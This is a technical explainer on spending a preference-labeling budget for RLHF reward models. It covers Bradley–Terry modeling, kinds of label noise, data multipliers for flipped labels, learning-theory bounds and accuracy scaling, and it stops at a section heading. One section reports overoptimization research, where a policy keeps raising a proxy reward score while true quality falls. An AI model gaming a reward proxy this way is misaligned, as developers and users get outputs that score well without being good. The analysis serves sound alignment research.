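# More Preference Labels or Cleaner Ones: Spending a Labeling Budget for Reward Models

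## What a labeling budget buys

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Chatbot developers need this number because nobody can write a formula for helpfulness or tact, and paying a person to grade every output during training would cost far too much. So they ask people a limited number of questions, fit a reward model to the answers, and then use its score in place of human judgment. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

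A labeler sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one, producing a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field's statistics, gives the usual reason for this format: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Labelers still get some pairs wrong, and so do AI judges, the language models that now do much of this work in place of people. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many cheap labels, some of them wrong, and fewer careful ones.

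### From one pair to an optimized model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a pair of summaries like those its labelers compared. The prompt is a Reddit post by a dog owner with a flea problem. Every treatment has failed except a drug called Comfortis, and the owner has read that some dogs react badly to it. According to summary A, the fleas are developing resistance to most products, including Comfortis. According to summary B, nothing has worked and Comfortis is not a long-term solution. Both summaries contain a mistake about the drug, though B keeps the owner's question about it. Suppose a labeler picks B.

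That choice joins a dataset of tens of thousands like it. To build the reward model, engineers typically take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in a layer with a single output, the score $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. What connects scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that a labeler prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

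$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, while a lead of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and developers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores until the human-written summaries averaged zero.

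Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Write $y_w$ for the response that the labeler chose and $y_l$ for the other one. The loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

and the training algorithm adjusts the model to bring down its average over the dataset. Suppose the reward model already puts B ahead by 4. A label for B produces a loss of 0.02, and the scores hardly move. If the labeler slips and clicks A, the loss is 4.02, and that one label pulls on the gap between the scores about 55 times as hard (own calculation). Nothing in the formula separates a wrong label from a right one. A wrong label therefore pulls hardest where the reward model was both correct and confident.

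Comparison pairs from one ranking are worth less than the same number of pairs from different prompts, so counting pairs can overstate what a budget has bought. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but those pairs are heavily correlated. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they treated all the pairs from one prompt as one training example instead.

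In the last stage, developers apply the reward model to the policy, the language model that writes the responses. They can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy step by step so that its responses score higher. Or they can leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-n, which samples n responses to the prompt, scores them all, and keeps the top one.

### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

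The reward model's score is a proxy for the quality the developer actually wants, which researchers call the gold reward. With human labelers, nobody can observe the gold reward directly, and estimating it from their votes is slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, they could track the gold reward while optimizing for the proxy score.

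At first both scores rose, but then the proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score fell. This is overoptimization, where raising the proxy's score further no longer raises the gold reward, or lowers it. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human labelers. Light optimization produced summaries that the labelers liked better, but heavier optimization produced worse ones, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. These are old models, but the setup is still in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) rebuilt it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to work out how much optimization the data allow.

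The usual measure of how far optimization has moved a model is KL divergence, written K. It is the average, over responses the optimized model writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is than it was under the starting model. If each of those responses has become ten times as probable, K is 2.3 nats, and if nothing has changed, K is zero. For best-of-n, the researchers calculate K as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Keeping the best of 8 responses gives a K of 1.2 nats, and keeping the best of 512 gives 5.2. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, which is still only about 10 nats.

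In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues explain that this is meant to keep the policy from producing text too unlike anything the reward model saw in training. When a reward model is trained on few labels, or bad ones, its score diverges from the gold reward on more outputs, and optimization tends to push the policy toward those outputs.

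### Three different things under the name of noise

People in this field may understand "noisy labels" to mean different problems. These problems have different remedies, so the distinction matters when deciding how to spend a labeling budget.

A random flip is a label reversed by chance, regardless of what the pair contains, as when a labeler means to click B and hits A. The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that name the wrong response as better. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) create random flips by swapping the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability. A single fixed rate is an idealization. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) list fatigue and inattention among the causes of bad labels and argue that the error rate depends on the example, with complex or ambiguous prompts drawing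 more disagreement.

Bradley–Terry labels vary naturally even when no annotator makes a mistake. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the Stiennon dataset, one where the vote split 11 to 11 and one where it was unanimous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two summaries are about equally good and the second two are far apart in quality, so the even split doesn't imply that eleven voters made a mistake.

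This variation carries information. If every labeler always marked the response with the higher gold reward, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 5 would produce the same label, and the dataset would not directly record how large either gap was. Gao and colleagues labeled their pairs this way and had to rescale the proxies' outputs afterwards because the labels left out the gold model's confidence. They also tried sampling the labels at random, which keeps this information but gave noisier results. Liu and colleagues give the general rule that a comparison's contribution to the estimate is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one response wins. That factor is 0.25 for an even match and 0.018 for a pair with a reward gap of 4, so the near-certain pair gives a reward model far less information when the contrast in features between the two responses is the same.

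The two kinds of variation affect the labels differently. The table's middle column shows the share of labels that go to the lower-reward response under Bradley–Terry alone, and the last column adds a 10% chance of a random flip (own calculation).

| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry only | With 10% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 11% |

Clear pairs are the best place to look for flipped labels, because flips account for nearly all the wrong labels there. On close pairs, flips are barely noticeable.

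Systematic error recurs on the same kind of pair. A labeler who mistakes length for thoroughness might choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one eight times out of ten. A hundred such pairs would yield 80 wrong labels, and ten thousand would yield 8,000, so the extra data would only reinforce the reward model's bias toward length. Something similar happened in an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). According to Stiennon and colleagues, the labelers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the trained model copied heavily. AI judges have biases too, and Pan and colleagues note that one is a bias toward verbose answers with false content.

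### Why disagreement is not a flip rate

People usually quote agreement rates to indicate how much label error a buyer should expect. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, which had supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Later measurements on other tasks are similar. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, reports human agreement of 67% overall, ranging from about 60% to 74% across task categories. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

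The agreement rate between two labelers does not determine how many of their labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a definite right answer and the labelers independently flip their labels at rate ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, and 73% agreement implies a flip rate of 16%, not 27%. If there are no flips but every pair has a reward gap of 1.65, Bradley–Terry variation alone also produces 73% agreement. Two labelers who always pick the longer response agree 100% of the time, however many of their labels are wrong (all own calculations).

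The summarization researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. The same people labeled both, so the difference came from the comparisons. When they had discussed a comparison, agreement reached about 95%. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from missed details or unsettled criteria, which careful work can fix, although people also tend to conform when they discuss their answers. Some disagreement reflects differences in taste. Liu and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, whose creators set out to record such differences rather than treat them as errors.

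Automatic checks don't reliably measure the noise rate either. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on several public datasets with human annotation. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer and 39% of HH-RLHF, figures they call estimated noise ratios. But a flag only means that a label looks improbable given the rest of the data, and a fair label on a close pair can look improbable too, so I would not use either number as ε in a formula.

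### Four ways to spend the money

Take an invented budget of 10,000 dollars, with crowd labels at one dollar and specialist labels at four.

The developer can buy 10,000 new pairs with one label each. New pairs bring new prompts, and with enough pairs, random labeling errors average out. Stiennon and colleagues mostly did this, collecting one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible.

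The budget can also buy three votes on each of about 3,300 pairs. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labelers on a shared subset, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A split vote also shows that the pair was close, which a single label can't. Majority voting doesn't correct an error that all three labelers share.

Better labelers would supply 2,500 pairs at the specialist price. They could be experts, a stronger AI judge, or the same people with clearer instructions and regular feedback. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model the difference, which multiplies the reward gap by a reliability factor β for each labeler. A labeler with a higher β picks the higher-reward response more consistently. β covers only consistency, but better labelers can also remove systematic error, provided they don't have the same bias as the people they replace.

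A developer who already has a dataset can also relabel old pairs. This requires no new prompts or responses, and the developer can spend the money on the labels that look doubtful. Relabeling makes the existing data more accurate but gives the reward model no new examples to learn from.

Choosing among these requires knowing how many cheap labels are worth one clean label. For random flips, this can be calculated from the effective sample size, which is the number of clean labels that would carry as much information as a given set of noisy ones.

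## Converting a flip rate into a number of clean labels

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 preference labels and a quarter of them are random flips. On evenly matched pairs, the dataset carries only as much information as 2,500 clean labels, because nobody can tell which labels are flipped. A developer who could find the flips would still have 7,500 good labels.

The loss is this large because each wrong label cancels a right one. If one response would lead by 1,000 labels when every label is correct, flipping 25% of them cuts the lead to about 500. The random scatter in the count stays about the same size, so the lead is half as large relative to the scatter. That ratio grows with the square root of the number of labels, so restoring it takes four times as many.

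### The information in a noisy label

Take a pair where the labeler would prefer the first response with probability $p$, as given by the Bradley–Terry model. Afterwards a random flip reverses the label with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded label can favor the first response in two ways: the labeler preferred it and no flip occurred, or the labeler preferred the other one and a flip did. Adding the two gives the observed probability

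$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With 10% flips, a response that should win 90% of the time wins 82% of the time.

Statisticians measure how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. In large samples the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total information, so if each label has half the information, the developer needs twice as many. Here the unknown quantity is the reward gap, written $\Delta$. For an outcome with two possible values the information is

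$$I = \frac{(dp/d\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator measures how quickly the probability moves when the gap changes, and the denominator is the variance of a single label. On the logistic curve $dp/d\Delta$ equals $p(1-p)$, so a clean label has information $p(1-p)$. Flips have two effects. They flatten the curve, so that $dq/d\Delta = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p(1-p)$, and they change the variance to $q(1-q)$. Dividing the noisy label's information by the clean label's leaves

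$$\frac{I_{\text{noisy}}}{I_{\text{clean}}} = (1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

For an evenly matched pair, $p$ and $q$ are both one half, the fraction on the right is 1, and the label keeps $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of its information. The data multiplier, the number of noisy labels that replace one clean label, is the inverse of this ratio. Since $q(1-q)$ equals $(1-2\varepsilon)^2p(1-p) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, the multiplier simplifies to

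$$M = 1 + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

Test designers use a curve of the same shape, called the four-parameter logistic model. Its floor allows for lucky guesses and its ceiling for careless slips. *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model* (Magis, 2013) analyzes how much information an answer carries under this model.

The table gives the multiplier for four kinds of pair, from an even match to one where the better response should win 98% of the time (own calculation).

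| Flip rate | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.75 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 24 |
| 25% | 4 | 5 | 9.3 | 39 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 8 | 15.6 | 68 |
| 40% | 25 | 33 | 68 | 307 |

On even pairs, a flip rate of 1% raises the number of labels needed by about 4%. The effect grows at higher flip rates. Lowering the rate from 10% to zero cuts the labels needed by a factor of 1.6, while lowering it from 40% to 30% cuts them by a factor of 4. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training with noisy preferences, cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40%. On even pairs, matching one clean label takes 2.8 noisy labels at a 20% flip rate and 25 at a 40% flip rate, so it matters a great deal whether such a figure counts flips or mere disagreement.

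Clear pairs lose a larger share of their information to flips because the size of a wide gap can be estimated only from the frequency of upsets, the rare labels that favor the weaker response. At p = 0.98, a 10% flip rate produces several times as many false upsets as real ones, so it becomes very hard to tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 3 or 5.

For a whole dataset, the developer should divide the total information from clean labels by the total from labels with flips, rather than average the pairs' multipliers. If half the pairs are even and half have p = 0.9, 10% flips give a multiplier of 1.74 (own calculation). This is closer to the figure for the even pairs because they had most of the information before any flips, provided that the two responses differ as much in their features on both kinds of pair.

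Clear pairs can still be worth buying. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that the model ranks first instead of the best one. Without any assumption about how clear the preferences are, the bound grows with the cube root of the squared error in the rewards. If the best response wins clearly on most prompts, the exponent rises from 1/3 toward 1. For a squared error of 0.001, this lowers the bound from 0.1 toward 0.001, ignoring constants. When the gap between two responses is wide, the model can rank them correctly despite some error in their rewards, so flips on clear pairs mostly reduce precision that may not be needed to choose between responses.

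Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 in a share of the comparisons that ranged from 10% to 80%, and regret rose with the share. A label drawn from these random probabilities is on average a coin toss, so it contradicts the label it replaces half the time. Their worst setting, 80%, is therefore the same as a 40% flip rate (own calculation).

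### The same factor in learning theory

Computer scientists knew the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ long before reward models existed. In 1988 Angluin and Laird analyzed learning from yes-or-no labels when chance flips each label with the same probability, which they called random classification noise. Each example in their setting has one right answer, so the labels don't have the natural variation of Bradley–Terry labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a modern account of the proof.

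Let $R$ be the share of examples that a candidate rule gets wrong. The rule disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label is intact, or when the rule is right and the label has flipped. The disagreement rate is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon(1-R) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)R$$

This is the same straight line as for $q$. On average, the better of two rules still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap between their disagreement rates shrinks by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. The gap between reward models shrinks in the same way when a developer tests them on noisy labels. Two models that are 90% and 85% accurate on clean pairs score 82% and 78% on test labels with 10% flips (own calculation).

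A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements has to tell a perfect rule from one with some unacceptable true error $a$. On noisy labels these differ by only $a(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the learner must estimate every rule's disagreement rate to within half of that. The number of examples needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of the precision. With $|H|$ candidate rules and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough to have

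$$m \ge \frac{2}{a^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

For a million candidate rules, with $a$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the formula requires about 14,000 examples with clean labels, or 56,000 with a 25% flip rate (own calculation).

That many examples suffice, but a better method might do with fewer. Diochnos notes that Laird later improved the dependence on accuracy from $1/a^2$ to $1/a$, and that Laird and Simon each proved lower bounds. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, state the best known lower bound for ordinary learners, whose main term is of order

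$$\frac{d}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,a}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of possible rules is. They prove that the same bound holds even for a learner that receives its examples as quantum states. Without flips the requirement is of order $d/a$. In the worst case, then, flips multiply the data needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, up to a constant, and a cleverer training algorithm can't avoid it.

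The learner in Angluin and Laird's model only has to find out which answer is right, while the Fisher calculation concerns the size of the reward gap. Their result is therefore consistent with the table, where the multiplier goes to infinity when there is a definite right answer ($p = 1$). A developer who only needs the reward model to rank responses can plan with a multiplier close to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, even on clear pairs.

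### Why a factor in error becomes its square in data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model first. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out how to correct its loss for random flips, and the same correction applies to the loss of a reward model. Write $L$ for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $L'$ for the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

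$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This works because the corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the loss that clean labels would have given. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is intact, and the clean loss enters the numerator with weight $1-\varepsilon$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label has flipped, so $L$ and $L'$ swap and the clean loss enters with weight $-\varepsilon$. Its average weight is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, which cancels the denominator. The loss on the opposite label has average weight $-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = 0$.

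But the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ also magnifies the random scatter from one dataset to the next. For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, the authors bound the estimation error by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 25% flips, the bound doubles. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of $n$, the developer needs four times as many pairs to halve it again. In general, if flips multiply the bound by some factor, the developer must multiply the number of pairs by the square of that factor to compensate. Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same conclusion, finding that a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ requires roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as clean labels would.

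This bound compares guarantees on the error, and the real errors could be smaller. The simple form above holds when training adjusts only the last layer's weights, with the features fixed. For a full neural network, the bound has an extra term that does not vanish as the amount of data grows. The theory also assumes the flip rate is known, although the paper suggests tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

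For reward models, a lower limit on the error comes from work on privacy. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, consider labelers who don't want anyone to know their true answers. A simple mechanism reverses each answer with a known probability before the developer sees it. The paper expresses the strength of this protection as a privacy budget. Converted into a flip rate, their lower bound on the squared error is of order

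$$\frac{d}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

For every flip rate $\varepsilon$ below 50%, this bound is within a factor of five of $d/n$ times $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ (own calculation). It applies to every estimator that uses labels with this much protection, and the paper constructs one that reaches it up to a constant factor.

### Flips from several sources

Labels can flip more than once. A labeler may click the wrong button, and later a faulty script may swap some of the columns. If the two sources are independent and have rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the final label is wrong when exactly one of them strikes, because two flips restore the original. So

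$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_2) + \varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_1), \qquad 1-2\varepsilon = (1-2\varepsilon_1)(1-2\varepsilon_2)$$

If a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped goes through a second stage that flips 10% at random, 26% end up flipped. One minus twice the flip rate multiplies across the two stages, so 0.6 times 0.8 gives 0.48. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies a related case in which random flips first hide the labelers' answers and corruption then alters the resulting labels. The multiplication rule applies there when the corruption is also random.

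The rule is useful for experiments because no researcher starts with a perfectly clean preference dataset. On even pairs, deliberately flipping a further 10% of the labels multiplies the data needed by 1.56, whether the original labels had no flips or 20%. An experimenter can therefore inject a known amount of noise and compare the measured increase in data needed with the formula, without knowing how many labels were already wrong. On clear pairs the rule still gives the correct flip rate, but the multiplier depends on how many labels were already flipped. At p = 0.9, injecting 10% flips multiplies the data needed by 2.6 if the labels were clean, but by 1.7 if 20% were already flipped, because the earlier flips have made the pair look less clear (own calculation).

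With this rule, the agreement between two labelers also puts an upper limit on the multiplier. Comparing their labels is like passing one label through two rounds of flips, so if they agree on a share $A$ of the pairs, $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is at least $2A - 1$. The summarization researchers agreed 73% of the time, which limits the multiplier to at most 2.2 on even pairs, unless they made the same mistakes (own calculation).

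### What ordinary training does with flips

Most developers train with the ordinary loss, which doesn't account for flips. With enough data, the model reproduces the observed probability $q$ instead of the true probability $p$. Liang and colleagues prove this for DPO, whose loss has the same form as a reward model's. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, $q$ is above 50% exactly when $p$ is, so the model still scores the better response in a pair higher.

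The gap between the two scores comes out too small, though. The model converts $q$ into a reward gap of $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, and small gaps shrink by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. Economists have found the same factor in survey data. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton showed in 1998 that errors in yes-or-no outcomes bias the measured effects in proportion to the sum of the two error probabilities, which is $2\varepsilon$ when errors occur at rate $\varepsilon$ in both directions. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* extends this result.

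Large gaps shrink more than small ones. However much better one response is, it is preferred in at most $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels, so the fitted gap never exceeds $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. The table shows the gap that ordinary training would fit with unlimited data (own calculation).

| True reward gap | 10% flips | 25% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
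| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Shrinking every score by the same factor would not affect best-of-n, because the same response would still score highest. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is more sensitive, because it weighs the size of the reward against the penalty. If 25% flips halve the small gaps, the policy moves as if the developer had doubled the penalty. The developer can lower the penalty to compensate, but no single adjustment undoes the ceiling, which shrinks wide gaps far more than narrow ones.

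The squeeze can even reverse the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose responses A, B, C and D answer the same prompt, and 10% of labels are flipped. A is 4 points better than D, and labelers compare those two directly, so the fitted gap is 2.05. B is 1.5 points better than C, which is 1.5 points better than D, and labelers compare only B with C and C with D. Each 1.5-point gap shrinks to 1.12, which puts B 2.24 above D. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A is a full point better (own calculation). Every pair that labelers compared is still in the right order. If labelers also compared other pairs, no set of scores could match all the flattened probabilities at once, so the fitted scores would be a compromise.

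A developer who has an estimate of the flip rate can build it into the likelihood by training the model's prediction of $q$, instead of $p$, to match the labels. Surprising labels then affect the scores less, because the likelihood allows for mistakes. In the flea example, where the reward model puts summary B ahead by 4 and the labeler clicks A by mistake, assuming 10% flips reduces that label's pull on the scores to about an eighth of what it was (own calculation). However, the guarantee that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for this method in the privacy paper requires the privacy budget to exceed the largest reward gap that the model allows. For random flips, that budget is exactly $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, the ceiling from the table, so with 10% flips the guarantee covers only gaps below about 2.2.

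The corrected loss in *Provably Robust DPO* has no such limit, but it handles a mistaken label in the opposite way. It gives every label more weight than ordinary training does, including the wrong ones, and relies on the right labels to outnumber them. In a small test with GPT-2, this correction recovered most of the reward that a policy trained with reinforcement learning lost when 40% of the labels were flipped.

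Another common remedy, label smoothing, treats each label as slightly uncertain by mixing in a little of the loss for the opposite label, $(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L'$. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this leaves the loss biased. By the multiplication rule, the bias from 10% smoothing shrinks the fitted gaps, on average, as much as another 10% of flips would. On labels that already have 10% flips, the ceiling falls from 2.2 to 1.5 (own calculation). Smoothing can still keep a model from overfitting individual wrong labels, but it doesn't restore the true reward gaps.

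### What the conversion assumes

The formula assumes that labels are independent, so the pairs from one ranking can't all be counted at full value. It also relies on Fisher information, which describes large samples. When there are few labels relative to the size of the model, the actual loss from flipped labels may differ from the multiplier.

Flips must also be equally likely in both directions. This is easier than it sounds for preference pairs, because the order of the responses is arbitrary, and Liang and colleagues note that swapping them turns one direction into the other. Suppose a labeler who favors the left side errs on 5% of the pairs where the left response is better and on 25% of the pairs where the right response is better. If the order on the screen is random, the two rates average to a flip rate of 15%. Randomizing the order doesn't help with a preference for longer responses,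 because that preference doesn't depend on position.

The derivation uses one flip rate for all pairs, but some pairs are harder and some labelers are more careless. Learning theorists call the version in which every example has its own rate, always below one half, Massart noise. When rates vary, the average can be misleading. For example, if half of 10,000 labels on even pairs are perfect and half are coin tosses, the average flip rate is 25%, and the set is equivalent to 2,500 clean labels for a developer who can't tell the halves apart. If the developer can identify the coin tosses, discarding them leaves 5,000 clean labels (own calculation).

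The conversion also requires knowing the flip rate. In Angluin and Laird's setting, it can be estimated from the data, because a perfect rule disagrees with exactly the flipped labels. Diochnos describes a procedure that guesses 25%, then 37.5%, then 43.75%, drawing new examples each time, until some rule disagrees with a clearly smaller share of labels than the guess. This doesn't work directly for reward-model data, because even a perfect reward model disagrees with some honest labels on close pairs.

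The reward model must also be able to represent the true rewards. Luo and colleagues split a reward model's error into a part caused by limited data and a part caused by the network's inability to express the true reward function. The multiplier applies only to the first part. If the network is too small or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for these labelers, more or cleaner labels will not remove the second part.

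The assumption that flips don't depend on the content of the pair is the most dangerous one to get wrong. Some dependence is tolerable. Diochnos shows that when an adversary gets a random chance to flip each label and chooses which chances to use, learning needs no more examples than under random flips at the same rate, provided that the true rule is among the candidates. But the right answer must keep its majority on every kind of pair. Labelers who mistake length for thoroughness can break that condition, and $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative on the pairs where they do.

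## Measuring what more labels buy

The data multiplier converts a number of noisy labels into an equivalent number of clean ones, but it doesn't measure how much more clean labels would improve the reward model. If a model trained on 40,000 pairs is barely more accurate than one trained on 20,000, then losing half the effective data to flipped labels does little harm. A developer can measure this by training models on different-sized subsets of an existing dataset.

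### Training on nested subsets

Hold back some prompts for testing and put the rest in random order. Train one reward model on the first 5,000 pairs, then start again from the same language model with the first 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. Each subset contains the one before it, so each step imitates buying more labels. Then plot accuracy, the share of test pairs where the model gives the chosen response the higher score, against the logarithm of the number of pairs $n$. Often the points lie close to a straight line:

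$$A(n) = a + b\,\log_2 n$$

The slope $b$ is the gain per doubling. For example, if the four models had scored 64.0%, 65.3%, 66.2% and 67.4% (invented figures), the best-fit line would have a slope of 1.1 points. Doubling again to 80,000 pairs should add about another point, but it would take 40,000 new labels, compared with 5,000 for the first doubling.

The gains are small, so the test set has to be large. Suppose two models give different answers on 15% of the test pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.2 points, which would hide the typical gain from doubling the labels. Reducing the error to half a point requires about 6,000 pairs (own calculation). Repeating the procedure with a different random order shows how much of the slope is due to chance.

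Wrong labels in the test set also flatten the curve, by the usual factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. If 16% of the test labels are wrong, a measured gain of 1.1 points corresponds to a true gain of 1.6 points, and a perfect model would score 84% (own calculation).

A larger subset also means more training updates. Aouad and colleagues trained their proxies for one pass over the data, with 600 comparisons per update, so the model with the least data received one update and the one with 300,000 comparisons received 500 (own calculation). With this kind of design, part of the gain may come from the extra updates. A developer can check this by giving the small subsets smaller batches or a second pass, and stopping training when accuracy on a separate validation set peaks.

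### Gains per doubling

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 summary comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 therefore raised accuracy by about 3.3 points, slightly less than quadrupling the model's size would have (own calculation).

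Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found a similar slope for dialogue. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they fitted accuracy on helpfulness data with a formula that includes 0.015 times the logarithm of dataset size. If that is the natural logarithm, each doubling of the dataset adds about 1.0 percentage point (own calculation).

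Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), is the usual evidence that the gains continue much further. Annotators supplied comparisons in weekly batches, and the team retrained reward models of several sizes as the data accumulated. Accuracy was still rising at the end. The accuracy curve follows only Meta's own batches, and Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons. The often-quoted figure of 2.9 million is the size of the whole data pool, which includes a further million from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Because the chat model that wrote the responses was improving from week to week, the curve mixes the effect of more data with the effect of newer data.

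Shen and colleagues compared the gains from doubling the number of labeled pairs on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs: Anthropic's HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback, which has synthetic labels; user votes from LMSYS's Chatbot Arena; and SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. On each dataset they trained a 350-million-parameter model, a 1-billion-parameter model and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones on every dataset. One of them, the chat version, had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF, but the pattern also held on datasets released after that model.

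The same team plotted the share of the data each model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy, which was at least half for SafeRLHF and 10% to 25% for HH-RLHF. This measure makes curves look flatter than they are, because random guessing, at 50% accuracy, already reaches 71% of a final accuracy of 70%. If HH-RLHF models end at 70%, the last 5% is 3.5 points over two to three doublings of the data, or roughly 1 to 2 points per doubling (own calculation). This is close to the slope for summaries. SafeRLHF is unusual, and its small size doesn't explain why, since the Chatbot Arena set is about as large and saturates sooner.

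Shen and colleagues use "effective sample size" to mean the effect of a dataset's size on the reward model, not the number of clean labels that would be as useful as a noisy set.

### Gains that don't carry over to other tests

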